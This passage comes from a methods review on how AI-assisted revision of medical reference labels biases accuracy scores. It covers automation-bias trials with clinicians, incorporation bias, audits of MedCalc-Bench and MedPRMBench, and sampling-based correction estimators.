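*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested the checking step more directly. Forty-six physicians who treat skin disease each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook. They had to mark whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could revise their own.

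Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: abandoned own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93/121 (76.9%) | 15/23 (65.2%) |
| None supports it | 17/50 (34.0%) | 2/25 (8.0%) |
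| All decisions | 110/171 (64.3%) | 17/48 (35.4%) |

The two columns correspond roughly to *h* and *f*, the chances that a reviewer accepts a right correction and a wrong one. Physicians were about four times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one when they saw no support in the passages, but only about 1.2 times as likely when they did see support. Checking therefore protected them well only when the passage looked irrelevant. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

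Apparent support was still informative. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians saw a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the others, so accepting a supported answer was usually the right choice. But that was mainly because CORA was right on most questions, which a team cannot assume when it is revising a reference to measure a model's accuracy.

The 65.2% comes from only 23 decisions. The physicians also judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. An experiment that assigned good and bad citations at random would settle this.

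How much an explanation helps also depends on whether a reader can test its steps. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. The 20 people who saw only the AI's answer answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, and the 20 who also saw its explanation answered 72.5% correctly. Those who saw the explanation agreed with the AI more often when it was right (89.2%, compared with 62.5%) and more often chose the correct answer when it was wrong (47.5%, compared with 27.5%).

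This is good evidence for the defence, since the question contained everything needed to test the reasoning. But on visual puzzles, another 27 people improved from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and when they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their score did not (48.8%). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify. Adding up the patients in a trial abstract resembles the logic questions, while judging a faint shadow on a scan resembles the visual puzzles.

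### Fluent reasoning for a wrong answer

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting a model's reasoning to clinicians. In the study, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 published cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

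| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first item) | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The ranges separate wrong diagnoses with a sound explanation from those with a faulty one. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically clear.

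Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their results support this in comparison with the ranked list, but radiologists were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis with the reasoning than with the short answer. Some of the reasoning's advantage probably arose because GPT-4 produced a new answer for each format and was right most often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where its output was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, radiologists scored 89.6% with the short answer, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. However, that comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference, and a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

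Errors in the reasoning seem to have deterred few radiologists. When the step-by-step diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was sound and 94.0% of the time if it was not. They may have recognised the diagnosis themselves and skimmed the explanation. One explanation printed in the paper includes a point headed "Pathological Confirmation", which reports that surgeons removed the patient's eye to obtain tissue but gives no laboratory result. The diagnosis happened to be correct, so accepting this argument did no harm.

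Other experiments have also found that explanations make advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to see. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice more often with explanations (74.6%) than without (69.9%), but overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7%) as without (40.0%). *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a system that located and explained recognised features of skin lesions. The system increased the trust of 116 clinicians, but they were no more accurate with it than with AI support that gave no explanations.

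### Trials that planted errors

In two randomised trials, researchers deliberately gave physicians wrong advice from a language model. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, trained doctors should have been able to identify these errors.

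| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the whole loss occurred in the other three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

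The trial shows that a course in critical evaluation does not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It can't show how much of the loss came from persuasion, because the comparison group received good advice and no group worked alone. Some physicians who received the planted errors may have made mistakes that they would also have made working alone, but that good advice would have prevented.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A warning about reliability may therefore help more than further reasoning. But the ratings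 came from three other language models, so using them in a label review would bring more AI judgement into the reference standard.

### Clinicians and AI in dialogue

A reviewer might resist persuasion better if the AI set out both sides. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built a version of GPT-4 that listed where its assessment of a case agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticised each diagnosis. Seventy clinicians used it, seeing the AI's assessment either before or after giving their own.

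Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, though the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. Clinicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first.

Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, so their trial provides little evidence about the effect of wrong advice. When the AI gave its opinion after the clinicians, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). One participant noticed that the AI had described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F as having a fever and corrected it, the kind of check the defence relies on.

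If an AI is usually right, showing its suggestion first will tend to look beneficial, because clinicians then gain from following it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found in a set of experiments that showing the suggestion first led to worse results when it was wrong, for both the public and primary care physicians. Spitzer and colleagues did not vary the order in their radiology experiment.

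The clinician's answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. The researchers had told the model to disregard the clinician's answer. A team that shows a model the original label and asks for its reasoning may therefore get an argument that favors that label, which would make the original labels look more accurate than they are.

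### Selective quotation and matters of interpretation

Even a passage that passes every check can mislead. Suppose a social worker also recorded in the Oakwood note that the patient rents a flat there and that nurses call in to give medication. A model that has answered "long-term care" could quote the medication chart accurately and leave out the social worker's entry. The reviewer then confirms that the chart is genuine and changes a correct label to a wrong one, based only on the part of the record that the model selected.

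A passage found by searching for support is also weaker evidence than one that a reader comes across by chance. Suppose that 20% of the paragraphs in notes about care-home residents suggest a care home, as do 5% of the paragraphs in other notes. If a reader opens one paragraph at random and it suggests a care home, the odds that the patient is a resident rise fourfold. But a model that searches ten paragraphs will find at least one that does so in 89% of the residents' notes and in 40% of the others (assuming the paragraphs are independent), so finding one raises the odds only 2.2-fold. A reviewer who treats the quotation as a chance find will overrate it. Reading the whole note avoids the problem but takes the time that the quotation was supposed to save.

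Reviewers can't settle some disagreements by checking the record. For example, no abstract will settle whether a dietary supplement counts as a drug, because the answer depends on how "drug" is defined. In these cases, the model's reasoning is an argument for one reading of the definition. A reviewer who finds it convincing may be right to adopt that reading, but the changed label then rests on the model's interpretation as well as on the record. Unless the team writes down the new rule and applies it to every case, the revised reference labels will use one definition for the flagged cases and another for the rest.

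### Answer, evidence or full argument

If the reasoning helps because of the passage it points to, a team could show reviewers only that passage. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and separate groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The table gives the workers' accuracy on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right on about 60% of these sentences.

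| What the workers saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Its verdict alone | Better than unaided | No clear difference |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than unaided |

The full argument helped workers most when the fact-checker was right and did serious harm when it was wrong. Quoted evidence without the reasoning or the verdict helped less but did no detectable harm. Workers who saw two opposing arguments did about as well as those who saw nothing.

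These benefits did not last into a later round, when the workers were more practised. The quoted evidence no longer helped them measurably, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate than they were unaided. Expert annotators may resemble the practised workers more than the beginners. If so, evidence alone would help them little, and the full argument could still mislead them.

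Several groups, including Spitzer and colleagues in a study of radiologists, have compared showing an answer alone with showing the answer and its reasoning. Of the experiments described here, only Jain and colleagues' tested showing located evidence without the answer, and its participants were not clinicians. The physicians who used CORA always saw its answer and citations together, so that study cannot separate the effects of the two. None of these experiments had clinicians re-adjudicate existing labels.

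In a label review, withholding the model's answer is also hard. If there are only two possible labels, reviewers who see the original label and know that the model disagreed with it can work out the model's answer. To prevent this, the team would have to hide the original label too, or mix in cases where the model and the label agreed.

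## When a revised reference is still independent of the model

Hiding the model's answer from reviewers stops it from swaying them, but the model can still affect the reference labels by determining which cases are reviewed. Whether a score on the revised labels measures accuracy depends on how the remaining label errors relate to the model's errors.

### What independence means

A reference is independent of a model if, given the true answer, errors in the reference are unrelated to errors in the model. Suppose that among patients who really have a disease, the reference misses 10% and the model misses 20%. If the errors are independent, both will miss the same patient 2% of the time (0.10 × 0.20). The same must hold among patients without the disease. With *D* for the truth, *R* for the reference label and *M* for the model's answer:

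P(*R*, *M* | *D*) = P(*R* | *D*) × P(*M* | *D*)

Independence must be judged given the true answer because a good model and a good reference usually agree just by both being right. Under this definition, a perfect reference is independent of every model, no matter who or what produced the reference, because it has no errors that a model could share.

A score can be wrong even when the reference is independent of the model. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the model and the clinicians were both 90% accurate and made independent errors, but the model scored 82% on the clinicians' original labels. When there are two possible answers, independent label errors make any reasonably good model score below its true accuracy, so readers can treat the score as a lower bound. If the errors are related, the score can be too high or too low.

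### Incorporation bias

Nobody can check the formula directly without knowing the truth, so diagnostic researchers usually ask how a reference was made, and in particular whether the test being evaluated helped to determine it. If it did, the study has incorporation bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, a critique of police tests for drug impairment, gives a medical example. A study tests whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery, and uses the surgeons' decisions as the correct answers. But the surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide, so the test helps to produce the outcome it is supposed to predict.

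*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that a reference based on clinical judgement often depends on the test being evaluated, because clinicians use that test to reach their diagnosis. The reference can also depend on the comparison test. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of a blood test for infection in newborns, found that the reference included the comparison test in 10 of 18 studies.

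Diagnostic review bias is a related problem in which the person who decides the reference label knows the test result, although the result is not formally part of the reference. That person may search harder for disease after a positive result.

A revised reference can have both diagnostic review bias and incorporation bias. Reviewers are open to the first when they read the model's answer before deciding. The second arises because a label stands without review whenever the model agrees with it. Cases where the model disagrees get a second decision while the others keep their first, which diagnostic researchers call differential verification. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that the resulting bias can go in either direction.

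### Five degrees of dependence

The table ranks five ways of making a reference, from most to least dependent on the model. The scores come from the same 1,000 cases, in which the model's true accuracy is 90%. They assume that people who see the model's answer accept all of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and that people who do not see it make no mistakes.

| How the team makes the reference | How a model's error becomes a "correct" label | Model's score |
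|---|---|---|
| The model writes the labels | Automatically | 100% |
| A person edits the model's labels | The editor leaves the error in place | 93.0% |
| A person re-adjudicates disagreements after reading the model's reasoning | The reviewer accepts the error, or the clinicians had already made it too | 93.7% |
| A blinded person re-adjudicates disagreements | The clinicians had made the same error, so nobody reviews the case | 91.0% |
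| Blinded people label cases that the model did not choose | The people happen to make the same error | 90.0% |

In this example, editing gives a slightly more accurate score than re-adjudication with the reasoning in view, because the editor sees all 100 of the model's errors, while the re-adjudicator never sees the ten that the clinicians shared. Editing still ranks as more dependent on the model for two reasons. First, an editor has no competing human label to prompt doubt, so the 30% is probably too low for editing. Second, re-adjudication keeps the original labels, so anyone can rescore the model on them, whereas editing leaves no unaided labels unless the team collects some separately, as Chow and colleagues did for their pathology reports.

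References with the same name can have different places in the ranking. Courvoisier and colleagues' "platinum standard" came from a reviewer who could read the models' justifications, while a study of knee X-rays discussed below uses the same term for a reference from a panel that saw no model output.

### Blinded readers can share the model's errors

Even the last row of the table does not guarantee independence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33, people made the labels by reading the same image the model received, and in one the source of the labels was unclear. Only eight used a fully independent source, such as a three-dimensional scan or tissue. None of the 44 studies described the model's output influencing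 the labels in their methods, so the review found no incorporation bias in the strict sense. But a reader and a model given the same X-ray will both miss a lesion that does not show up on it.

Such lesions are common. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed, compared with 89% for a three-dimensional scan. Alkhattab and Bokhary worked out what this could mean for a model that finds 90% of the lesions that readers mark and raises false alarms on 2% of the teeth they pass. If the model's answers depend on the disease only through what readers can see, its sensitivity to the disease itself is

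0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26

The paper presents this as a scenario rather than a correction, because a real model might detect lesions that readers miss, or miss more of the same ones. One family of commercial products had a sensitivity of 92.3% in a study that used people reading the same X-rays as the reference, and 47.9% in another that used blinded readers of three-dimensional scans. The two studies also differed in size, patients and design, so the choice of reference may explain only part of the gap.

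Blinding a reader to the model's output prevents incorporation bias, but only information that the model did not have can expose errors that come from a shared source. Whether a study needs such information depends on its claims. A careful reading of a hospital note can settle whether the note mentions a nursing home, but not whether the patient lived in one, because the doctor may have left that out. The model and every reader would then make the same error.

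Alkhattab and Bokhary classified the 44 studies with the help of Claude Opus 5 and then checked each classification against quoted sentences. In the ranking above, this is close to editing a model's labels. It does not create a circular score, because nobody used the classifications to evaluate Claude. Independence is relative to a particular model, so a reference that is useless for scoring one system may still be good for another purpose.

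### The circularity argument

The case against scoring a model on labels it helped to revise has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A score can be read as accuracy only if one knows how errors in the reference relate to errors in the model.
2. In a revised reference, the model's answers determined which labels a reviewer reconsidered, and may have influenced the reviewer's decisions.
3. Both kinds of influence make the remaining errors in the reference more likely to match the model's.
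4. The score therefore counts some of the model's errors as successes, and the score alone does not reveal how many.

The third premise holds even if the blinded reviewer makes no mistakes. In the 1,000 cases, such a reviewer leaves only the ten errors that the clinicians and the model share. The model shared one in ten of the reference's errors before the review and shares all of them afterwards, so the review makes the reference far more accurate but less independent of the model.

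If a revised label is true, it doesn't matter that a model suggested it, because a true label contains no error for the model to share. This argument is strong when anyone can verify the correction, for example by adding up the treatment groups in a trial abstract. It is weaker when the only evidence for the new label is that the model proposed it and a reviewer agreed. It also applies only to the changed labels, so any errors the review never reached remain.

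Another option is to flag cases with one model and score a different one. This helps if the two make different mistakes, but models often resemble one another. In the vaccine study by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's labels matched Llama's more closely than either matched those of unaided people. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 27 of the flagging model's errors in the 1,000 cases. A second model that makes 80% of the same errors would score about 1.6 percentage points higher than it would with correct labels. One that makes only 10% of them would score about 2.2 points lower, because some of its correct answers would be marked wrong. The scores can therefore favor models that resemble the flagging model, even when the flagging model itself is not scored.

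A third reply, that a human made the final decision, holds only if that person would have rejected a wrong answer. Otherwise, their approval is not independent evidence. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians always made the final decision, yet they often gave up a right answer when a cited passage seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

Statistical correction helps little once a reference standard depends on the test. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* (2026) reviewed studies in which the appearance of the tongue was both the test and, apparently, part of the reference standard. It concluded that no adjustment in a meta-analysis could restore independence.

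### MedCalc-Bench

The audit of MedCalc-Bench by Ye and colleagues replaced one set of model-made labels with another. To make the original labels, GPT-3.5 matched patient notes to suitable medical scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and computer scripts did the arithmetic. Some of the errors in these labels are obvious. GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin in one note, and a script counted one item of a coma scale twice. Another question requires a correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

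Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each of the 1,047 test answers five times without seeing the original label. The runs agreed closely enough to yield a new label in 887 cases. In 220 of these the new value differed from the original by more than 5%, and in 66 the output was that the question could not be answered from the note. These 286 cases are the "at least 27%" of labels reported in the audit as likely wrong or impossible to compute. The figure therefore counts disagreements between two model-based procedures, and physicians checked only some of them.

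The 50 cases that physicians recomputed came from these 286, which the team had ranked by size of disagreement, with "cannot be computed" at the top. Each case was decided by a single physician, who was also an author. The physicians' answers matched the original label in 10 cases and the new label in 37. Because the sample excludes, by design, every case in which the two labels agree, this result does not mean that the original labels are right only 20% of the time.

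If the 50 cases were representative of the 286, about 229 of the 286 original labels would be wrong, or 22% of the whole test set (18% to 24%, using the paper's confidence interval). About 74 of the new labels would also be wrong. The sample probably overrepresents clear-cut errors, which would make the first estimate too high. On the other hand, nobody has checked the 601 cases in which the two labels agreed, or the 160 in which Gemini's runs did not settle on an answer. An appendix to the paper counts all 761 as cases where the two labels are within 5% of each other, but the 160 have no settled new label to compare.

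The new labels also depend heavily on a model. Physicians supplied 50 of the 887 labels. The other 837 come from Gemini, except for any that the team revised after noticing a systematic mistake. In the ranking above, this counts as a model writing the labels with a physician spot check. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the five runs share one model and one prompt, so the vote would not correct a consistent misreading of a scoring rule.

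Four leading models score 16 to 23 percentage points higher on the new labels. If those models made all of the estimated 74 errors that Gemini made, about 8 points of that rise would be undeserved. So at least half of the rise looks real, provided that the physicians' sample is representative. Dropping the 160 unsettled cases probably also raises the models' scores, since those cases are likely to be harder.

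The same audit includes a training experiment with both a circular test and a better one. The team trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one on the original labels and one on Gemini's.

| Who supplied the test answers | Trained on original labels | Trained on Gemini's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (887 cases) | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| Physicians (50 cases) | 38.4% | 51.9% |

The first row is partly circular, because Gemini produced both the training labels and the test labels for the copy that did better. In the second row, physicians produced the test labels, and the result still favoured Gemini's labels. The test cases were those where the old and new labels differed most, so the 13.5-point gap would be smaller on a random sample. It is still good evidence that Gemini's labels are closer to physicians' judgement on disputed cases.

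Some questions may have no single true answer. Many notes describe several visits but don't specify which one the score should cover. Older US guidance converts methadone doses above 60 mg a day to morphine equivalents by multiplying by 12, while current guidance multiplies by 4.7. In such cases "errors given the truth" is hard to define, and the choice between two defensible answers determines which models look accurate.

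### MedPRMBench

In most revisions a model proposes a correction and a person decides, but in *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models could block physicians' corrections. The benchmark tests whether an AI system can find the faulty steps in a chain of medical reasoning. Language models inserted errors, such as a skipped allergy check, into correct chains, and the system recorded which steps were now wrong. Eighty-six physicians then reviewed the reasoning and the proposed labels. A physician's correction stood only if at least two of three models supported it. Otherwise the team dropped the question, as it did for 1,600 of 14,982 candidates (11%).

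Every remaining label therefore has automated support, because either the system proposed it and the physicians accepted it, or a physician proposed it and the models approved it. Physicians and models disagreed on the dropped questions, which probably include many of the mistakes that physicians can spot and models can't. If a model judged 90% of the steps correctly in the remaining questions and 60% in the dropped ones, its accuracy on the full set would be about 87%, assuming chains of similar length.

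A failed vote could also mean that the physician was wrong, so the filter probably removed some bad corrections. The labels are also partly independent of the models, because the location of each planted error was known. But someone still has to judge whether an altered step is clinically wrong and whether later steps repeat the mistake. Zheng and colleagues include the physicians' first annotations and the models' votes in the public release, so other researchers can rebuild the labels without the filter.

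Two physicians separately annotated 1,000 of the questions and agreed on 84.7% of the steps (kappa 0.69). However, both saw the same proposed labels, and the researchers kept a proposed label whenever a physician accepted it. This may account for some of the agreement.

The paper's main evidence for the value of the physicians' work has a similar weakness. A model trained without the physicians' corrections found 6.6 percentage points fewer of the faulty steps than a model trained with them, and it raised false alarms on more of the correct chains (5.6% versus 2.1%). But the test labels had gone through the same review and vote. The physicians evidently changed the labels consistently enough for a model to learn the pattern, but checking whether the changes were right would require labels from outside the process.

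### The knee X-rays

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) scored the same decisions against two references, one of which involved no model. Fifty-one high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis twice, four weeks apart, once with help from an AI classifier and once without. The classifier was deliberately mediocre, matching 70% of the labels in the public repository that supplied the images. It was trained on other images and labels from that repository.

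A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images from 0 (healthy) to 4 without seeing the repository's labels, the classifier's output or the students' answers. They met to settle their disagreements. The panel graded 23 of the 50 images 1 (doubtful), and the main analysis excluded those images.

AI assistance raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against the repository's labels, and from 78.4% to 80.8% when scored against the panel's labels on the 27 remaining images. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the students were more likely to be right with the AI's help.

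| Images | Labels | Odds ratio | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Repository | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| 27 clear images | Panel | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| 27 clear images | Repository | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| 23 doubtful images | Repository | 1.37 | <0.001 |
| All 50, doubtful counted as healthy | Panel | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| All 50, doubtful counted as diseased | Panel | 1.11 | 0.271 |

The benefit shrank in the main analysis mostly because the doubtful images were removed, not because the labels were independent. On the 27 clear images, the two sets of labels give almost the same result. The last two rows are a fairer test of relabelling because they keep all 50 images. In that comparison, the benefit is smaller and not statistically significant. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the panel's main result (0.93 to 1.45) includes the repository's 1.23. Two secondary tests against the panel's labels, however,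 found a small benefit.

Baltay and colleagues do not say that the panel was right and the repository wrong. The three readers' initial grades had a kappa of only 0.181, or 0.381 when the grades were reduced to healthy or diseased, and the panel gave higher grades on average than the repository. The researchers had also selected no images that the repository graded 1 (doubtful), so every image the panel called doubtful counted as a disagreement. The panel was independent of the classifier but not very reliable. A team that gains independence may lose some accuracy, and vice versa.

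The results for the doubtful images suggest how a model can benefit from sharing a reference's conventions. On these images, seeing the classifier's answer raised the students' accuracy against the repository's labels by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 on the clear ones. Where experts could not say whether a knee was diseased, the AI helped by moving students toward the repository's choice. But the data do not show that the classifier had learned the repository's mistakes. It matched the repository on 17 of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with the label, and on 18 of the other 22. The researchers had also fixed the number of classifier errors when they selected the images, so this sample can't be used to estimate how closely its errors would normally follow the repository's.

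Forcing doubtful cases into "yes" or "no" is itself a known source of bias. At the symposium *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018) presented simulations of this effect for expert panels. In the knee study, how doubtful images were handled affected which mistakes the students seemed to make. When these images were left out, the students missed disease every time they wrongly followed the AI. When the images were counted as healthy, about 70% of such mistakes were false alarms.

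### When the model sees the clinicians' answer first

Errors can also pass from clinicians to the model. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model first worked from the case description alone, then from the same description with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

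The models' answers moved toward the clinician's anyway. The share of runs in which a model listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the equivalent share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models named it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, perhaps partly because they copied it. When the list was misleading and omitted the correct diagnosis, they named it 5.4 points less often. The rate dropped by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, but did not drop for Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered accuracy in the three models Lopez and colleagues tested this way.

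This kind of influence is hard to spot in a revised reference, because a mistake the model copies from a clinician becomes a shared error if the original label also contains it. This can happen even if the model is never given the label, because a clinic letter often includes the writer's own diagnosis, and an annotator and a model may both copy it unchecked.

A model that checks existing labels may also be biased toward accepting them. The MedCalc-Bench audit allows a rough comparison, because it ran Gemini on the test set once with the original labels shown and once with them hidden. Gemini flagged 279 labels when they were shown and 286 when they were hidden. The similar totals suggest that showing the labels did not make Gemini much less likely to flag them, though the two passes used different instructions and may not have flagged the same cases.

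## Study designs that test or limit the bias

Most safeguards limit the model's influence on either which cases people review or what they decide, but not both. Blinding a reviewer doesn't help with cases the reviewer never sees, and a reviewer who can read the model's argument can still be persuaded by it, even if more cases are sent for review. Teams therefore need to combine safeguards, and the practical limit is usually how many cases they can ask experts to read.

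### Blinded review with control cases

A reviewer blinded to the model's answer and the original label can't anchor on either, but may still read differently if they know that every case is disputed, for example by looking harder for a faint sign of disease. Mixing in control cases, on which the model and the original label agreed, hides which cases are disputed. Researchers can also use the controls to measure how often reviewers depart from the original label even when the model agreed with it.

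Lee, Gual-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy*, used this design to audit a model that checks photographs of blood from infected mice for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. An earlier team had marked the position of each parasite. Lee and colleagues cut the photographs into quarters and labelled a quarter positive if the marked centre of a parasite fell inside it. The model matched those labels on 376 of 420 test images.

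Three epidemiologists who co-authored the paper but had not helped build the model then judged whether each of 84 images showed a parasite. The images were all 44 disagreements and 40 randomly chosen controls. The readers worked separately, saw neither the labels nor the model's answers, and did not know the mix of disagreements and controls. A majority vote decided the result for each image.

| Images | Scored | Original label kept | Original label overturned |
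|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent false positives | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Apparent false negatives | 33 | 30 | 3 |
| Positive controls | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Negative controls | 20 | 15 | 5 |

Lee and colleagues describe the nine overturned disagreements as annotation errors, but the five changed controls make that less certain. The readers were instructed to count any recognisable piece of a parasite, whereas the original rule required its centre. If a parasite lay across a cut, a quarter without its centre could be negative under the original rule and positive to the readers, without anyone having made a mistake.

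In the negative controls, the readers found a parasite in a quarter of the images, although neither the label nor the model had indicated one. At that rate, they would have overturned about three of the 11 apparent false positives even if the model's answers had carried no information. They overturned six, but with so few images the difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, *P* = 0.13). Lee and colleagues attribute the six to parasites that the earlier team had failed to mark, which may be true of some or all of them. The votes alone aren't enough to distinguish missed parasites from the effect of a broader rule.

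The controls matter even more for the model's score. Changing the nine labels would raise its accuracy from 89.5% to 91.7%. But the readers reviewed only 20 of the 130 images that the model and the label both called negative. Nine changes among the 130 would cancel the gain. If the readers changed a quarter of all 130, as they did in the sample, accuracy would be about 84% and sensitivity would fall from 88% to 80%, though precision and specificity would still rise. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of changed labels runs from 9% to 49%, but even 9% would put accuracy at about 89%, slightly below the original 89.5%.

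Lee and colleagues acknowledge that extending the correction to these images would partly offset the gains, but by their own counts it would more than cancel the gain in accuracy. They rightly based all their main results on the original labels.

The 40 controls nearly doubled the readers' work, but a team that leaves them out loses the comparison. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* kept the original diagnosis wherever the AI agreed with it and sent only the discrepancies to an unblinded review. The pathologists could order further tissue stains, which gave them evidence that the AI did not have. Still, nobody knows how many diagnoses they would have changed in a similar review of cases where the AI had agreed. Blinding does not make reviewers reliable either. Members of the blinded panel that regraded the knee X-rays often disagreed with each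 other.

### A random sample of agreements

If the controls are a random sample of the agreements, researchers can also use them to estimate the number of shared errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* acknowledges that it is unknown how often the annotators and the models were both wrong, a gap that such a sample would fill.

In the earlier test of 1,000 cases, the model scored 91% after a perfect reviewer had settled the 180 disagreements, half of them in its favour. If blinded reviewers also read a random half of the 820 agreements and found five in which the shared answer was wrong, there would likely be about ten shared errors in total. The model would then have been right in about 810 agreements and 90 disagreements, and its estimated accuracy would fall to 90%.

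The general version divides the cases into groups, such as agreements and disagreements. Let *N* be the number of cases in the whole test. In group *g*, let *N*<sub>g</sub> be the number of cases, *n*<sub>g</sub> the number that reviewers read, and *c*<sub>g</sub> the number of those in which the model was right. Then

estimated accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ *N*<sub>g</sub> × (*c*<sub>g</sub> / *n*<sub>g</sub>)

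In the example this is (180 × 90/180 + 820 × 405/410) / 1,000 = 0.90. Each reviewed case has weight *N*<sub>g</sub>/*n*<sub>g</sub>, so a disagreement counts once and a sampled agreement counts twice. The estimated sensitivity is the total weight of the truly positive reviewed cases that the model classified as positive, divided by the total weight of all truly positive reviewed cases.

Diagnostic researchers developed this method for studies in which only some patients have the definitive test, such as a biopsy. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes it as multiplying each count by the inverse of the verification rate. The Begg–Greenes formula in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* does the same calculation with patients grouped by test result. In a label review, cases have to be grouped by both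 the model's answer and the original label, because both determine whether a case gets a second look.

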